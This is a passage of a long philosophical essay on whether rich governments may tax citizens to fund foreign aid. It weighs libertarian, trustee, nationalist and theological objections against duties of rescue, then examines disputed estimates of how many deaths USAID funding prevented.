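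The second duty, to rescue societies from mass despair, is Collier's own proposal. Until about 1850, he writes, incomes did not differ greatly between countries. Industrialisation then raised living standards enormously in the West and Japan while other countries stagnated, and by the late twentieth century people in poor countries could see how much better others lived. Most countries have since offered their people a believable prospect of prosperity, but a minority have not. If an economy is both poor and stagnant, no redistribution inside the country will help, and despair is a rational response. He thinks rich societies have a duty to help such countries escape.

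This duty depends on people's prospects, not their present income. Collier imagines three equally poor families in China, Chad and Brazil. The Chinese family has good reason to expect its life to improve. The Brazilian family may not, but Brazil is rich enough to help its own poor, and foreign money would only excuse wealthy Brazilians from paying. Only the family in Chad lives in a society that outsiders have a duty to rescue.

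Collier's duties would change what aid pays for. He supports life-saving medicine, including HIV drugs, but doubts that donors should fund primary schools, which he thinks any government must provide if it wants legitimacy with its citizens. For countries without hope, he prefers power stations, roads and subsidies for the first reputable firms to invest there. He would take the cost of cutting carbon emissions out of aid budgets, since most of the benefit goes to people in the distant future. He would also consider paying for soldiers. Mali kept its military budget small, partly to please donors, and Islamist insurgents then defeated its army. Oil-rich Chad ignored the donors and built the strongest army in the region. Since the official aid total excludes military equipment, a government could follow Collier's second duty and record less aid.

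The evidence for the first duty is decent but not conclusive. Giving to Haiti shows that people wanted to help, not that they thought they had to. If half of households gave, a tax would also compel the half that didn't. A libertarian could cite the donations as proof that compulsion is unnecessary. Collier offers no comparable evidence for the second duty and concedes that people accept it only in an "inchoate" way. By his own test, taxing people for emergency relief is easier to justify than taxing them for development, where he says most aid goes.

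Ordinary people can fail to recognise a duty they have, as people in slave-owning societies did. Collier's test is therefore more convincing as a condition on when a democracy may compel its citizens than as an account of what they owe.

### The libertarian objection

Libertarians think that no amount of popular support would make the compulsion right. The American philosopher Robert Nozick held that forcing people to help others is a continuous interference in their lives and violates their right to do as they like with what is rightfully theirs. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson reaches the same conclusion by treating enforceable rules as a kind of bargain. In his account, which Gilabert sets out in detail, a society may enforce only rules that every rational person would accept because each gains by them. A ban on force passes this test, since nearly anyone can use force and nearly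 everyone would suffer from it. In his account, a right to assistance fails it, because the person who is made to help loses the choice, while the person who gets no help is no worse off than before.

Narveson thinks that helping when the cost is low, as with the drowning child, is a virtue. He thinks we may encourage it and criticise its absence, and that distance matters only where it raises the cost. But he does not think we may enforce it, so he considers it wrong to take money "from first-world taxpayers in order to feed starving folks". He makes an exception for compensation. If a country became rich by theft or fraud, its victims can demand repayment.

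Gilabert first replies that Narveson assumes what he needs to prove. A ban on force protects weighty interests such as the safety of one's body. Narveson has to show that an interest in keeping one's whole pre-tax income is just as weighty, and weightier than a destitute person's interest in being rescued.

Gilabert's second reply challenges the bargain. Narveson concedes that anyone might meet with accident or disease, so even rich people have reason to support a norm of helping. If they still wouldn't agree to enforce it, that is presumably because the very rich know they will probably never need the help. But if bargainers may use that kind of knowledge, the strong can also reject a ban on robbing the weak, which is the rule libertarians most want to keep. If instead they bargain without knowing who they will turn out to be, they will want insurance. Gilabert gives an example with two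 people who each need at least 4.5 units to meet basic needs. One scheme gives them 4 and 6, and another gives them 4.5 and 5.5. A person who didn't know which of the two she would be ought to choose the second, because it removes any chance of destitution.

The example is simple because both schemes add up to ten. If taxes greatly reduced the total, the choice would be harder. Gilabert's dilemma also does not affect Nozick's position, because the rights Nozick defends do not come from a bargain. Gilabert says that the dispute between Nozick's followers and their opponents has reached an impasse.

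Rescue laws are a problem for both kinds of libertarian. Article 223-6 of the French penal code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril when they could do so, or call for help, without risk to themselves or others. Section 323c of the German criminal code also punishes failure to help in an emergency. People who think such laws are legitimate must give up the principle that nobody may ever be forced to help. They can still object to aid, because these laws apply to someone who comes upon an emergency, and a phone call is often enough to comply. But a tax demands less of a person than a law that requires him to get into the water. Legal systems also differ on this duty. English law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, and Vermont, one of the few American states with such a duty, sets a maximum fine of 100 dollars.

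### Wellman's samaritan state

A more ambitious reply argues that the duty of rescue is what justifies having a state at all. In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Wellman begins by taking seriously a bumper sticker he saw as a child that read "Taxation is slavery!" He admits that both take part of what someone's labour produces without consent, and he rejects the easy ways of telling them apart. Consent to government does not distinguish them, because few citizens have ever given it. It is also not enough that the state benefits the people it coerces, because an investment company may not seize my savings just because it would manage them well.

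Wellman instead defends the state because it supplies vital benefits that people could not get without it, and does so without imposing unreasonable burdens. Without common rules, police and courts, he thinks, even well-meaning people would end up in violent disputes over property and revenge. He justifies coercing each person by the benefits to others. *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (Wellman and Simmons 2005) describes obeying the law as each person's fair share of the communal job of rescuing compatriots from the dangers of life without a state. Most of us would let a man take a stranger's car without asking if it were the only way to get a dying person to hospital, and on Wellman's view the state may tax us for a similar reason.

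His argument concerns compatriots, but the rescue premise does not obviously depend on nationality. Each state has a practical reason to provide law and order mainly at home, since it controls only its own territory. That reason doesn't apply to food or malaria drugs, which a government can send abroad. If a fellow citizen's peril can justify taxing me, it is hard to see why the peril of a foreigner whom the state could save at the same cost never can.

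Wellman's co-author, the American philosopher A. John Simmons, denies that this or any other argument establishes a duty to obey the law. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, thinks that samaritanism matters but cannot ground a requirement to support the central functions of the state. It does seem a weak basis for funding armies and courts, which are expensive, because the duty covers only rescues at reasonable cost. Emergency aid costs far less and looks much more like a rescue, so someone who rejects Wellman's defence of the state could still accept the same reasoning for aid. The case for aid is weaker on whether coercion is necessary. Voluntary gifts cannot provide a legal system, but charities do feed people, so coercion is necessary for aid only if charities would leave many people without help.

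### Tesón and the claims of private life

Fernando Tesón, a law professor at Florida State University, makes a milder objection in *Foreign Aid and Freedom* (2024). He thinks that any duty to give to the global poor is weak, and that governments of rich countries should first remove barriers to trade and migration. He says he does not oppose foreign aid as such, and he does not argue that forcing people to help is always wrong.

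Tesón's main reason is that people have projects of their own. Singer asks donors to give up what is unimportant, but Tesón questions who should decide what that is. He imagines a middle-class opera lover who spends all his spare money on recordings and trips to Milan. Even smart clothes may matter deeply to somebody, and he calls an official ranking of such pursuits authoritarian. In his view, only a person who doesn't much care about the clothes has some duty to give the money away.

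This is a serious problem for a principle that requires individuals to keep giving. A modest tax avoids much of it. The state doesn't have to judge whether opera matters more than clothes, because it takes a small amount from both enthusiasts and lets them decide what to cut, so neither has to give up a way of life. If aid took a fifth of everyone's income, Tesón's objection would apply in full.

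Tesón also thinks it unfair to make blameless people pay for the results of bad government elsewhere. He considers the reply that if a parent throws a baby into a pond, a passer-by must still pull it out. He agrees about the baby but not about the poor, because he thinks people living under a corrupt ruler bear the main responsibility for removing him. That may hold for a population over decades, but a two-year-old with malaria has no more control over her government than the baby has over its parent. Tesón makes exceptions that point this way. He grants that aid has sometimes done good in health emergencies and says his worry about encouraging dependence does not apply to some forms of aid, especially health aid.

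### Officials as trustees for their citizens

Libertarian arguments against taxing people to help foreigners also rule out taxing them to help their poor neighbours. Most politicians who want to cut aid support public pensions, schools and hospitals, so they cannot use these arguments. They need one that applies to foreigners but not to citizens, and the usual one is that officials are trustees. On this view, a government works for its people as a lawyer works for her client, and should not spend their money on anyone else. Tesón reports that many people hold this view, though his own argument doesn't depend on it.

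Several considerations support it. Schaefer, in *USAID cuts*, a 2025 essay by the bioethicist G. Owen Schaefer, mentions that people often see a government's legitimacy as resting on the expectation that it will act in its people's interests. A government also coerces its citizens and so owes them something in return, its money comes largely from them, and it usually understands their needs better than those of foreigners. Schaefer accepts all of this and still concludes that rich states have strong duties abroad, because the points support giving citizens priority and do not show that foreigners count for nothing. (How much priority is a separate problem.)

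Suppose a guardian manages a rich child's property, and they pass a pond where another child is drowning. The only rope within reach belongs to the rich child, and using it will ruin it. The guardian's job is to protect her belongings, but nobody thinks it forbids him to throw the rope. She would have a duty to throw it herself if she could, and a good representative carries out the duties of the person he represents as well as pursuing her interests. So the trustee objection defeats the case for government aid only if citizens themselves owe foreigners nothing.

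Its defenders can answer that a guardian who began sending a tenth of a child's income to famine relief would exceed his authority, however good the cause. That is true, but voters, unlike the child, can authorise aid through the legislature they elect. Congress had approved the US aid money that the Trump administration froze in January 2025, so if officials are trustees, they were withholding money that the taxpayers' own representatives had voted to spend. When a legislature itself votes for cuts, that objection no longer applies, but voters still can't give officials a permission that they don't have themselves. If no voter may let a child drown to save a trivial sum, voters may not instruct officials to do so.

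Some aid also benefits the donor country, which should make it acceptable even if a government is strictly a trustee for its citizens. Collier sees nothing wrong with this "mutual benefit". He argues that it makes donors more reliable, gives the recipient the dignity of being party to a deal, and may lead to larger budgets. But it can also lead governments to move money away from where it does the most good, so he wants them to compare each such project with the best purely charitable use of the same money. Tesón is more pessimistic. He notes that when the United States sent millions of COVID-19 vaccines abroad in 2021, the government said they would help to neutralise Chinese and Russian influence, and he thinks such strategic aims often interfere with development. A duty of rescue would require sending the vaccines even where no rival was offering any.

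### Nagel and Rawls on what survives the border

Some philosophers think that states owe their own citizens a kind of justice that they don't owe foreigners. The best-known defence is Thomas Nagel's 2005 essay "The Problem of Global Justice". Nagel asks why it should be unjust for luck to decide who is rich within a country but not between countries. He answers that citizens have a "dual role" (quoted in Pomona College's course notes *Nagel on Global Justice*, 2018). The state forces its rules on them and also acts in their name, so they share responsibility for those rules and may demand a justification for any arbitrary inequality the rules produce. A foreigner turned back at the border can't make the same demand, because nobody asks her to accept the system as her own. The border policy only has to avoid violating her basic human rights.

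There is a good objection to basing the case for equality on citizens' responsibility for the rules. The case would then seem to weaken under a dictatorship, where citizens have no say, and that would be perverse. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel starkly state Nagel's thesis that there is no justice outside the state, and that without a global state there can be no global justice.

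Nagel thinks that rich people plainly owe some help to those threatened by starvation or easily preventable disease. He holds that basic duties to rescue people from immediate danger depend only on our ability to put ourselves in another person's place, not on shared institutions. But he rejects a duty to make incomes more equal across borders. A finance minister could cite him against a global income tax, but not as a reason to stop aid such as emergency food.

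The American philosopher John Rawls also stops short of global equality. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he sets out principles for the foreign policy of liberal societies, including a duty to assist "burdened societies", whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government. The duty ends once such a society can run its own affairs, even if it is still much poorer than its helpers. Rawls doubted that money alone would get a society to that point. His target resembles that of Collier's second duty, but Collier would want help to continue if a country reached Rawls's target and its people still had little hope of prosperity.

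Rawls assigns his duty directly to whole peoples, so it doesn't need the argument that the state inherits its citizens' duties. It also differs from a duty of easy rescue, because building institutions takes decades and may not be cheap. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* groups Rawls, Nagel and David Miller as minimalists, who reject the strong duties to foreigners that a worldwide version of Rawls's domestic theory would create. A minimalist can deny every positive duty to foreigners, as libertarians do, or accept a weak duty of easy rescue.

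Calling the duty humanitarian leaves open whether a government may tax people to meet it, since libertarians would say that a state may not enforce duties of humanity. Gilabert's distinction helps here, because whether a duty is enforceable depends on how important it is and whether people can meet it without compulsion, not on whether the helper and the victim share a government.

### "That's the government's job"

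If governments have a duty to rescue people abroad, citizens may feel that paying taxes fulfils their own duty. Singer rejected this excuse in his 1972 essay and again in his later book *Practical Ethics*. In the book he agrees that raising government aid is the surest way to increase total aid substantially. But he argues that refusing to give privately makes sense only if it will push the government to give more, and that people who refuse have to show that it will. Otherwise, in his view, they are letting people die now for a very uncertain gain.

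The reply depends on governments giving too little. If a state met the whole need from taxes, its citizens would have no further duty to give, and someone who already pays for generous public aid can fairly count that towards their share. Since the aid cuts, few people can use this excuse. By the same reasoning, ministers who cut aid and point to charities have to show that charities will replace the money, not just that they could.

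Singer also notes that rich people may still have a duty to give even if the libertarian objection is right. Someone can agree with Nozick that the poor have no right to our money and that taxing us for their benefit is wrong, and still think it wrong not to give, because we are entitled to do many things that we ought not to do.

### The argument in 2025

The American cuts brought these disputes into public debate. In his order freezing aid, Trump took the trustee's position by judging aid by American interests. Later in January, in an interview about immigration, Vice President JD Vance appealed to the Christian idea of *ordo amoris*, the order of love, under which a person cares first for family, then for neighbours and fellow citizens, and only then for the rest of the world. Pope Francis replied in a February letter to the American bishops. He wrote that the parable of the Good Samaritan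 shows the true order of love, which extends to everyone without exception.

In July, Public Discourse, a conservative American journal, published a defence of aid by a writer who works at a mission hospital in Kenya. The writer concedes that America is not responsible for solving every problem and that the prospect of a death can't justify every new government programme. But the writer argues that the order of love describes love, not duties, and is hard to apply to a state because 340 million citizens are not a neighbourhood. The drugs that keep an HIV patient alive cost about 335 dollars a year, less than one month's rent for a homeless American veteran. The writer also says that most Americans want some of their taxes to help the neediest people abroad, which, if true, would do much to meet Collier's test.

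Schaefer, writing the same month, is harsher, calling the cuts "a clear moral failure". He argues that a dollar does so much more in a poor country that foreigners' interests still carry considerable weight even when a government gives its own people a good deal of priority. He adds that colonialism and exploitation contributed to rich countries' wealth, so these countries also owe a remedy. Libertarians can accept the second argument in principle, since Narveson allows compensation for theft and Tesón thinks past wrongs such as colonialism can sometimes create a duty of aid. However, this duty differs from a duty of rescue because the money would go to the descendants of those who were wronged, who may not be the people in most danger, and because a country with a cruel colonial history would owe more than an equally rich one without.

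Both the administration and its critics acted as though the United States owed foreigners something. The State Department's waiver for life-saving assistance may have had more to do with politics than principle, but it matches the exception that Nagel and Collier make for rescue from immediate danger. An official who accepts that exception cannot also hold the strict version of the trustee objection.

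## How far a government may put its own citizens first

A government that owes foreigners rescue can still owe its own people more. Philosophers call these extra duties special obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines them as obligations to particular people, such as friends, relatives, fellow citizens or anyone we have made a promise to, rather than to everybody. They are a standard objection to consequentialism. A consequentialist can advise a mother to feed her own children first because she is in the best position to do it, but not simply because they are hers.

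Most defenders of aid accept that a government may in some sense put its own citizens first. How far it may do so depends partly on why citizens have a stronger claim on it than foreigners do.

### Why citizens might have a stronger claim

One common answer is reciprocity. Citizens pay for one another's schools and hospitals and may have to fight for one another, so they owe one another something in return. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, calls this the model of a mutual-benefit society. He thinks it fits an odd feature of the law, which is that a state must often treat foreigners better than its own people. A state may conscript its citizens but not foreigners, and it may tax what its citizens earn abroad but not what foreigners earn in their own countries. It may also dam a river when this deprives its own citizens downstream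 of water, but not when it disadvantages people in the next country. These rules make sense if a country is like a club whose members carry the burdens and share the benefits, while outsiders do neither.

Goodin rejects the model because countries don't treat membership this way. Guest workers may contribute for years without getting the rights of citizens, while people born with severe disabilities get support for life even if they will never pay in as much as they take out. Most of us think that support is right, and a country that provides it should not treat a foreigner's inability to repay as a reason to let her die. Reciprocity does explain why someone who has paid into a pension scheme is entitled to draw on it and a foreigner is not. But it doesn't apply to the pond case, where the passer-by expects nothing back from the child.

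A second answer is that citizens live under shared institutions, which Nagel argues entitles them to demand a justification that outsiders can't. If a state builds good schools in one region and neglects another, parents in the neglected region can demand an explanation, but parents abroad can't. This supports giving citizens strong priority in matters of equality. It gives much less support for putting them first when a foreigner is about to die, because she isn't asking for equal treatment under the state's rules.

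David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, bases priority for compatriots on national identity. He thinks an attachment can create special duties if it is valuable in itself and does not rest on injustice, as loyalty to a criminal gang does. In his view, national attachments pass this test, and a shared identity also helps people run a democracy and accept social justice among themselves. But he holds that a nation must balance partiality against human rights and fair dealing with outsiders. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, he thinks people everywhere have certain basic needs, so we have a responsibility to protect the basic human rights of people in other countries. This goes further than his scepticism about an individual's duty to rescue distant strangers might suggest.

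How far a government may favour its own citizens is hard to say. The philosopher Gillian Brock complains in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) that Miller leaves unclear how strong our positive duties to foreigners are compared with our duties to fellow nationals. A minister choosing between HIV drugs abroad and shorter hospital waiting lists at home gets little help from him, though he does say she may not treat the foreign patients as nobody's concern.

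### Goodin's lifeguard

Goodin argues that special obligations to citizens get all their moral force from the general duties people have to everyone. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. If they all jumped in, they would get in each other's way, and several might drown. So they appoint a lifeguard, whose special duty to save the swimmer is everyone's general duty assigned to one person. Hospital patients likewise do better when each is assigned a particular doctor than when every doctor divides his time equally among all of them. Goodin thinks states have special duties to their own citizens for the same reason, that the world's people are better off if everyone has a particular protector.

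A consequentialist can accept this account, since it justifies partiality by its results. But if the lifeguard is absent or incompetent, the duty returns to the other people on the beach, and if a state is unable or unwilling to protect its people, its people become the "residual responsibility" of all other states. Goodin adds that a fair division of the work would give each state enough resources for the people in its care. Miller had objected that it is wrong to put the badly off in charge of the badly off and the well off in charge of the well off. Goodin agrees, but says that this is a criticism of the world's actual borders, and that his own model supports it. He concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, and "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

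On this view, a foreigner's greater need matters mainly when her own government has failed her, whatever the reason. Collier is stricter and would leave it to rich Brazilians to help poor Brazilians. Goodin would rather have outsiders step in than let people suffer because whoever is responsible for protecting them refuses to act.

The theory faces two difficulties. First, the residual duty falls on all states together, so any one donor can point to the others, as the bystanders around Singer's pond could. This excuse is weaker for a donor that already runs the clinic, since it has in effect taken on the lifeguard's role. Second, the theory makes citizenship seem too interchangeable. A hospital can reassign a patient to an equally good doctor without wronging him, but many people would feel wronged if their government transferred its duties to them to an equally competent foreign state. Miller's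 appeal to identity explains that feeling, but it doesn't follow that the feeling could justify letting someone die.

Goodin also asks whether a well-off Swede who knows that the welfare state would feed her children must send all her family's food to starving Africans. He avoids concluding that she must by saying that one of our most important duties is to organise politically so that the whole community does the rescuing. Unusually, his theory therefore supports government aid more directly than private giving.

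### A queue, a weight or a share

"Citizens first" can mean at least three things for a budget:

- **A strict queue.** The government spends nothing on foreigners until it has met all its citizens' needs.
- **A partiality weight.** It counts a benefit to a citizen as worth, say, ten times the same benefit to a foreigner, and funds whatever then does the most good.
- **A budget share.** It sets aside part of its budget for foreigners, spends it as well as it can, and does not compare each foreign programme with a domestic one.

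Only the queue permits a rich country to spend nothing on aid however much good that aid would do. With a weight of ten on citizens' interests, a foreign programme takes priority whenever it does more than ten times as much good per dollar as the domestic alternative, so aid would fall to zero only if no such programme existed. A weight high enough to exclude aid in every possible case would be equivalent to the queue. A budget share rules out zero aid because it is meant to satisfy a claim that foreigners are assumed to have.

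Suppose a government has enough money either to resurface a road, which would save one commuter a minute a day, or to buy drugs without which a woman abroad will die. If a smoother road counts as a need, a queue that serves citizens' needs first puts the road ahead of the drugs. Hardly anybody who says that citizens come first would accept that. They can sensibly reply that the road is a convenience, not a need, but then the queue demands much more of the government, because foreigners' needs come before its citizens' conveniences. A government that followed this rule could refuse to give any aid only if it had also stopped paying for anything its citizens merely want, such as opera houses and supersonic airliners, and I know of no government that has tried to do that.

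Needs at home also never run out. Stephen Pope, a theologian at Boston College, argues in the Jesuit magazine America that if a country must meet them all before it helps anyone else, it postpones its duties abroad indefinitely, which amounts to denying them.

Weights have their own problem, because they allow small benefits to add up. If curing a headache is worth a millionth of a life, and citizens count a hundred times as much as foreigners, then curing 10,000 citizens' headaches is worth as much as saving one foreign life. Scanlon's method of comparing one person's objection with another's avoids this result, since no single headache is nearly as bad as a death. A government that uses weights would need to either apply them only to harms of similar seriousness or accept such trade-offs.

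### Alexander's calculation

Scott Alexander tries to work out how heavily someone would have to weight fellow citizens over foreigners to justify ending PEPFAR in *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow To The Best*, an early 2025 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He assumes that the programme costs about 6 billion dollars and saves about 250,000 lives each year. The estimate of lives saved depends on what would have happened without the programme.

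Many people had asked whether Americans should get that money instead. Alexander replies that it would raise other federal spending from roughly 1,500 billion dollars to 1,506 billion, not go to the best domestic programme. If officials had always funded the best programmes first, the extra money would go to something about as bad as the worst programme already funded. If they chose at random, it would go to something average. He expects a result in between. His example of a bad programme is a 42-billion-dollar plan for rural broadband that, he writes, had failed to connect anyone.

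He then estimates how much good such a programme does. The philosopher Toby Ord had found that, of two charities chosen at random, one is on average 100 times as effective as the other. Alexander assumes a similar gap between PEPFAR and its likely replacement, which would therefore save about 2,500 American lives or do something equally good. The weight needed to prefer the replacement is

250,000 ÷ 2,500 = 100.

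So anyone who would cancel PEPFAR to fund it must count an American life as worth more than 100 foreign lives. Alexander doubts that many people hold a finite ratio that high, and suspects that those who would cancel the programme place no value on foreign lives.

The 2,500 figure is the least well supported. Ord's finding was about charities, and Alexander says he first guessed a gap of 1,000, then settled on 100 after rough checks. If the domestic programme saved 25,000 lives, a weight just above 10 would justify the switch. If instead PEPFAR saved only 100,000, the threshold would be 40. But both estimates would have to be far off for the threshold to fall to a weight most people would be comfortable with.

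Alexander's wording doesn't match his own estimate. He writes of killing five million foreign children to fund a sixth of the broadband plan, but he estimates that PEPFAR would need 20 years and 120 billion dollars, nearly three times the cost of the whole plan, to save five million people.

Some would answer that Congress could send the money to an excellent programme at home. Alexander asks why, if anyone in government could do that, they haven't already moved money there from the bad programmes. Events in 2025 give him some support. Stephen Pope (2026) notes in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris* that the administration that cut aid also cut food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans. Alexander acknowledges that the savings could instead have reduced the deficit or paid for tax cuts, though he thinks this makes the benefit to Americans even less certain.

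Alexander uses a weight to make his case but rejects weights as a general method. He argues that once we give a group any value at all and start calculating, its claims quickly overwhelm everything else. With his weight of 10, for example, a government would have to keep moving money abroad as long as foreign programmes did more than ten times as much good as domestic ones, which could take a large part of the budget. He would instead spend about 1 percent of the federal budget on foreigners, as effectively as possible, and regard their claim as met. PEPFAR would easily qualify for this money. He thinks only someone who wanted less than 0.1 percent of the budget to go to aid would cut PEPFAR.

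Alexander admits that he has no principled way of choosing 1 percent. The figure is also smaller than it sounds, because federal spending is a little under a quarter of the American economy, so 1 percent of it is about a third of the United Nations target for aid. A fixed share doesn't rise with need, even in a year of famine, and a government that has already spent it may refuse a rescue that would cost almost nothing, like a passer-by who ignores a drowning child because he saved another one last week.

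A further objection is that a government that sets a share for aid is still weighting its citizens' interests above foreigners', only less openly. If the next 6 billion dollars would do 100 times as much good abroad and the government spends it at home, it is acting as though its citizens counted at least 100 times as much. Alexander could reply that people who give a tenth of their income to charity don't compare every later purchase with a stranger's life, and we don't conclude that they think strangers are nearly worthless. On this view, they have limited what morality can demand of them. That is a reasonable defence of having a limit, but it can't show that 1 percent is the right one.

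### The order of love

The best-known argument of 2025 about putting citizens first was theological. ChurchLeaders' *Was What Vance Told Hannity About Immigration Actually a ‘Christian Concept’?* quotes at length from the interview that started it, in which Vice President Vance said that an American leader's compassion "belongs first to your fellow citizens". He added that this did not mean hating people outside the country. In the Christian order of love he described, foreigners came last: "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world".

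Rory Stewart, a former British Conservative MP, called this "less Christian and more pagan tribal". Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, and asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to his own children as to a stranger thousands of miles away.

Stewart could say no and still support aid. A father who values his child's life at twice a stranger's puts his child first, and so does one who sets aside 1% of his income for strangers. Vance's words "after that" might mean a strict order of priority or only an order of attention. Stephen Pope reads them as implying that a loved one's minor needs come before a destitute stranger's extreme needs. That reading is possible, but Vance did not say it, and he was talking about immigration.

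His defenders were more specific. James Orr, in First Things' *JD Vance States the Obvious About Ordo Amoris*, points out that the Greek word for "neighbour" in the parable of the Good Samaritan comes from a word meaning "near". He takes the lesson to be that we must help those "within the compass of our practical concern", however different from us they are, rather than all victims everywhere. Stephen Pope objects that Orr does not explain how to tell who falls within it. A patient in a town where a government already has clinics and staff seems to fall within that government's practical concern.

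Catholic Culture's *The 'ordo amoris' and the bottom line* defends Vance differently, on the grounds that the Samaritan paid the innkeeper with his own money and imposed no burden on anyone else. This is an objection to taxing people for aid, and it would apply no matter how much a foreigner's life counted.

Pope Francis's reply, the Vatican's *Letter of the Holy Father to the bishops of the United States* (2025), is mainly about deportations and mentions neither Vance nor foreign aid. Francis denies that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people, but he gives no guidance on how a state should divide its budget. The American bishops' conference connected the issue to aid in its answer (USCCB, 2025), praying for families suffering from the "sudden withdrawal" of aid and asking that the government keep its earlier commitments to people in desperate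 need.

Augustine's view of whom to help is useful to a finance minister because it treats closeness and need as separate claims. He thought that since we can't help everyone, we should especially care for those whom place, time or opportunity has brought close to us. If two people need something that you can give to only one, and neither has the greater need or the closer tie, he said you should draw lots.

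In *Question 31. Beneficence* of the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent), Thomas Aquinas compares love to a fire, which heats most what is nearest. He also says that in certain cases one ought to help a stranger in extreme necessity before one's own father, if the father's need is less urgent. Where one person is closer and another needier, he thinks no general rule can decide between them, and he leaves the choice to the judgment of a prudent person. His view rules out a strict queue in which those closest always come first, and it gives little support to assigning closeness a fixed weight.

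Other Catholics drew similar conclusions in 2025. National Catholic Register's *Catechist-in-Chief?* (2025) quotes Terence Sweeney, a philosopher at Villanova University, who says that for Augustine the needs of the needy "always trump my superfluous goods". This is close to Singer's moderate principle. The columnist Ross Douthat approved of Vance's general ranking but thought that serious need outside one's circle can override it, though he found it not easy to say what this requires of a superpower's government.

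Aquinas's test settles some cases. A foreign patient who will die without HIV drugs has priority over a citizen who wants faster broadband, but not over a citizen equally close to death.

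## How many deaths aid prevents, and at what cost

A dying foreign patient has the kind of claim Aquinas describes on an aid budget only if she would die without the donor's money. Singer's third premise, that people in rich countries can prevent deaths by giving, depends on the same condition. A passer-by can see that the child in Singer's pond will drown without help, but nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient in Zambia if a foreign government had never paid for her pills.

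### When a death counts as prevented

Aid prevents a death only if the person would have died without it, whatever others did to replace it. Suppose a donor funds a clinic with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would die within a year if their drugs stopped. If the donor leaves and the health ministry takes over 700 of the patients, about 30 die. So the donor was preventing about 30 deaths a year, not 100. The rest of its money was freeing up ministry funds, and the benefit of that money was whatever else the ministry could buy with them.

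The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that has estimated the effects of the American cuts, calls figures like the 100 "gross lives saved". These figures leave out any response by other donors or by the country itself, as do most of the large numbers in the public debate.

Aid can only postpone deaths. A child who survives malaria at two may live another sixty years, whereas an HIV patient kept alive by donor-funded drugs this year needs them again next year. Two programmes that prevent the same number of deaths can therefore add very different amounts of life.

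Researchers have tried three ways of estimating how many deaths aid prevents. They have compared countries that received more aid with countries that received less, divided spending by an assumed cost per life saved, and, since 2025, studied what happened where aid stopped.

### Comparing countries

The best-known estimate comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), whose *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* appeared in The Lancet in July. They followed 133 low- and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021, sorted each country in each year into one of four bands by USAID spending per person, and estimated how death rates differed between the bands. Their model compares each country with itself over time to control for lasting features such as climate or colonial history. It also adjusts for things that change, including income, sanitation, the number of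 doctors and public spending on health.

| USAID funding per person per year | All-age death rate, compared with lowest band | Under-five death rate, compared with lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| $1.97–3.96 | 6% lower | 14% lower |
| $3.97–7.09 | 9% lower | 20% lower |
| $7.10 or more | 15% lower | 32% lower |

At the highest level of funding, deaths from HIV were 65 percent lower and deaths from malaria 51 percent lower. Deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect, did not differ significantly, and this is some evidence that the model isn't just measuring general progress. Cavalcanti and colleagues used the model to estimate that if USAID had spent nothing and everything else had stayed the same, 91.8 million more people would have died over the 21 years, including 30.4 million children under five.

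The researchers acknowledge that a study of this kind strongly supports a causal effect but isn't definitive evidence of one. It also can't show which USAID programmes were responsible for the effect.

### The dispute over 92 million

Aaron Brown, a statistician at New York University, thinks the total is absurd. In Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?*, he calculates that about 79 million more people would have died by 2021 if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level. If the total were right, USAID would have caused more than the whole improvement, leaving none of it to be explained by economic growth, better medicine or other donors.

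The journalist Kobe Yank-Jacobs pointed out that the world's population aged over those years, so the death rate would have risen if nothing had improved. Brown accepted this in Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026). Holding death rates constant at each age raises his figure to 160 million and lowers USAID's supposed share to a little under three-fifths, which he still finds absurd.

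The true number could be even higher than 160 million. That estimate assumes that without progress each age group's death rate would have stayed at its 2001 level, but HIV was still spreading in 2001 and untreated patients would have died in growing numbers. Shares of credit can also add up to more than 100 percent. If a patient needs both American pills and a Kenyan nurse to survive, each of them prevented her death. Cavalcanti and colleagues similarly write that a large effect for USAID doesn't rule out equally large effects for other donors or local governments.

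Brown has better arguments about the method. USAID spent most per head in countries where other donors were also spending heavily, and the main model does not adjust for other donors' aid, so some of the effect attributed to USAID is probably theirs. The model does adjust for several things that USAID itself paid for, such as piped water and education, and adjusting for an effect of aid can distort the estimate in either direction.

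How the model handles time matters most, because average USAID funding per person roughly doubled over the period while death rates fell nearly everywhere. Unless the model removes the worldwide trend, anything else that rose steadily would also appear to save lives. Brown complains that the researchers used special variables to ignore years that didn't suit them. This is not quite right, because such variables allow deaths everywhere to be higher or lower in a given year, and the model still compares countries within that year. Including one for every year would be the standard remedy for Brown's own worry about trends. The paper is unclear about whether its main model does this. Its methods section lists variables only for a few periods of crisis, but its discussion refers to country and year effects.

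*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a partial replication on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this choice matters. It uses a much simpler model of all-cause deaths, without the Lancet study's adjustments for income, sanitation and other factors. Sorting countries into funding bands across the whole period, as the original study apparently did, gave death rates about 13.5 percent lower in the best-funded group, close to the published 15 percent. Sorting them separately within each year cut the difference to about 6 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A different statistical model for the counts of deaths gave about 5 percent, also indistinguishable from zero.

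The author suspects that the researchers tried specifications until they got a strong result. A commenter replied that removing all the adjustments weakens the test, so some insignificant results are to be expected, and that luck could hardly produce such a consistent pattern across so many diseases. Cavalcanti and colleagues also report that their result survived many alternative specifications, including the same alternative model for counts. The replication shows that an estimate of this type can halve when a researcher makes a different, equally defensible choice, but it doesn't show that anyone manipulated the analysis.

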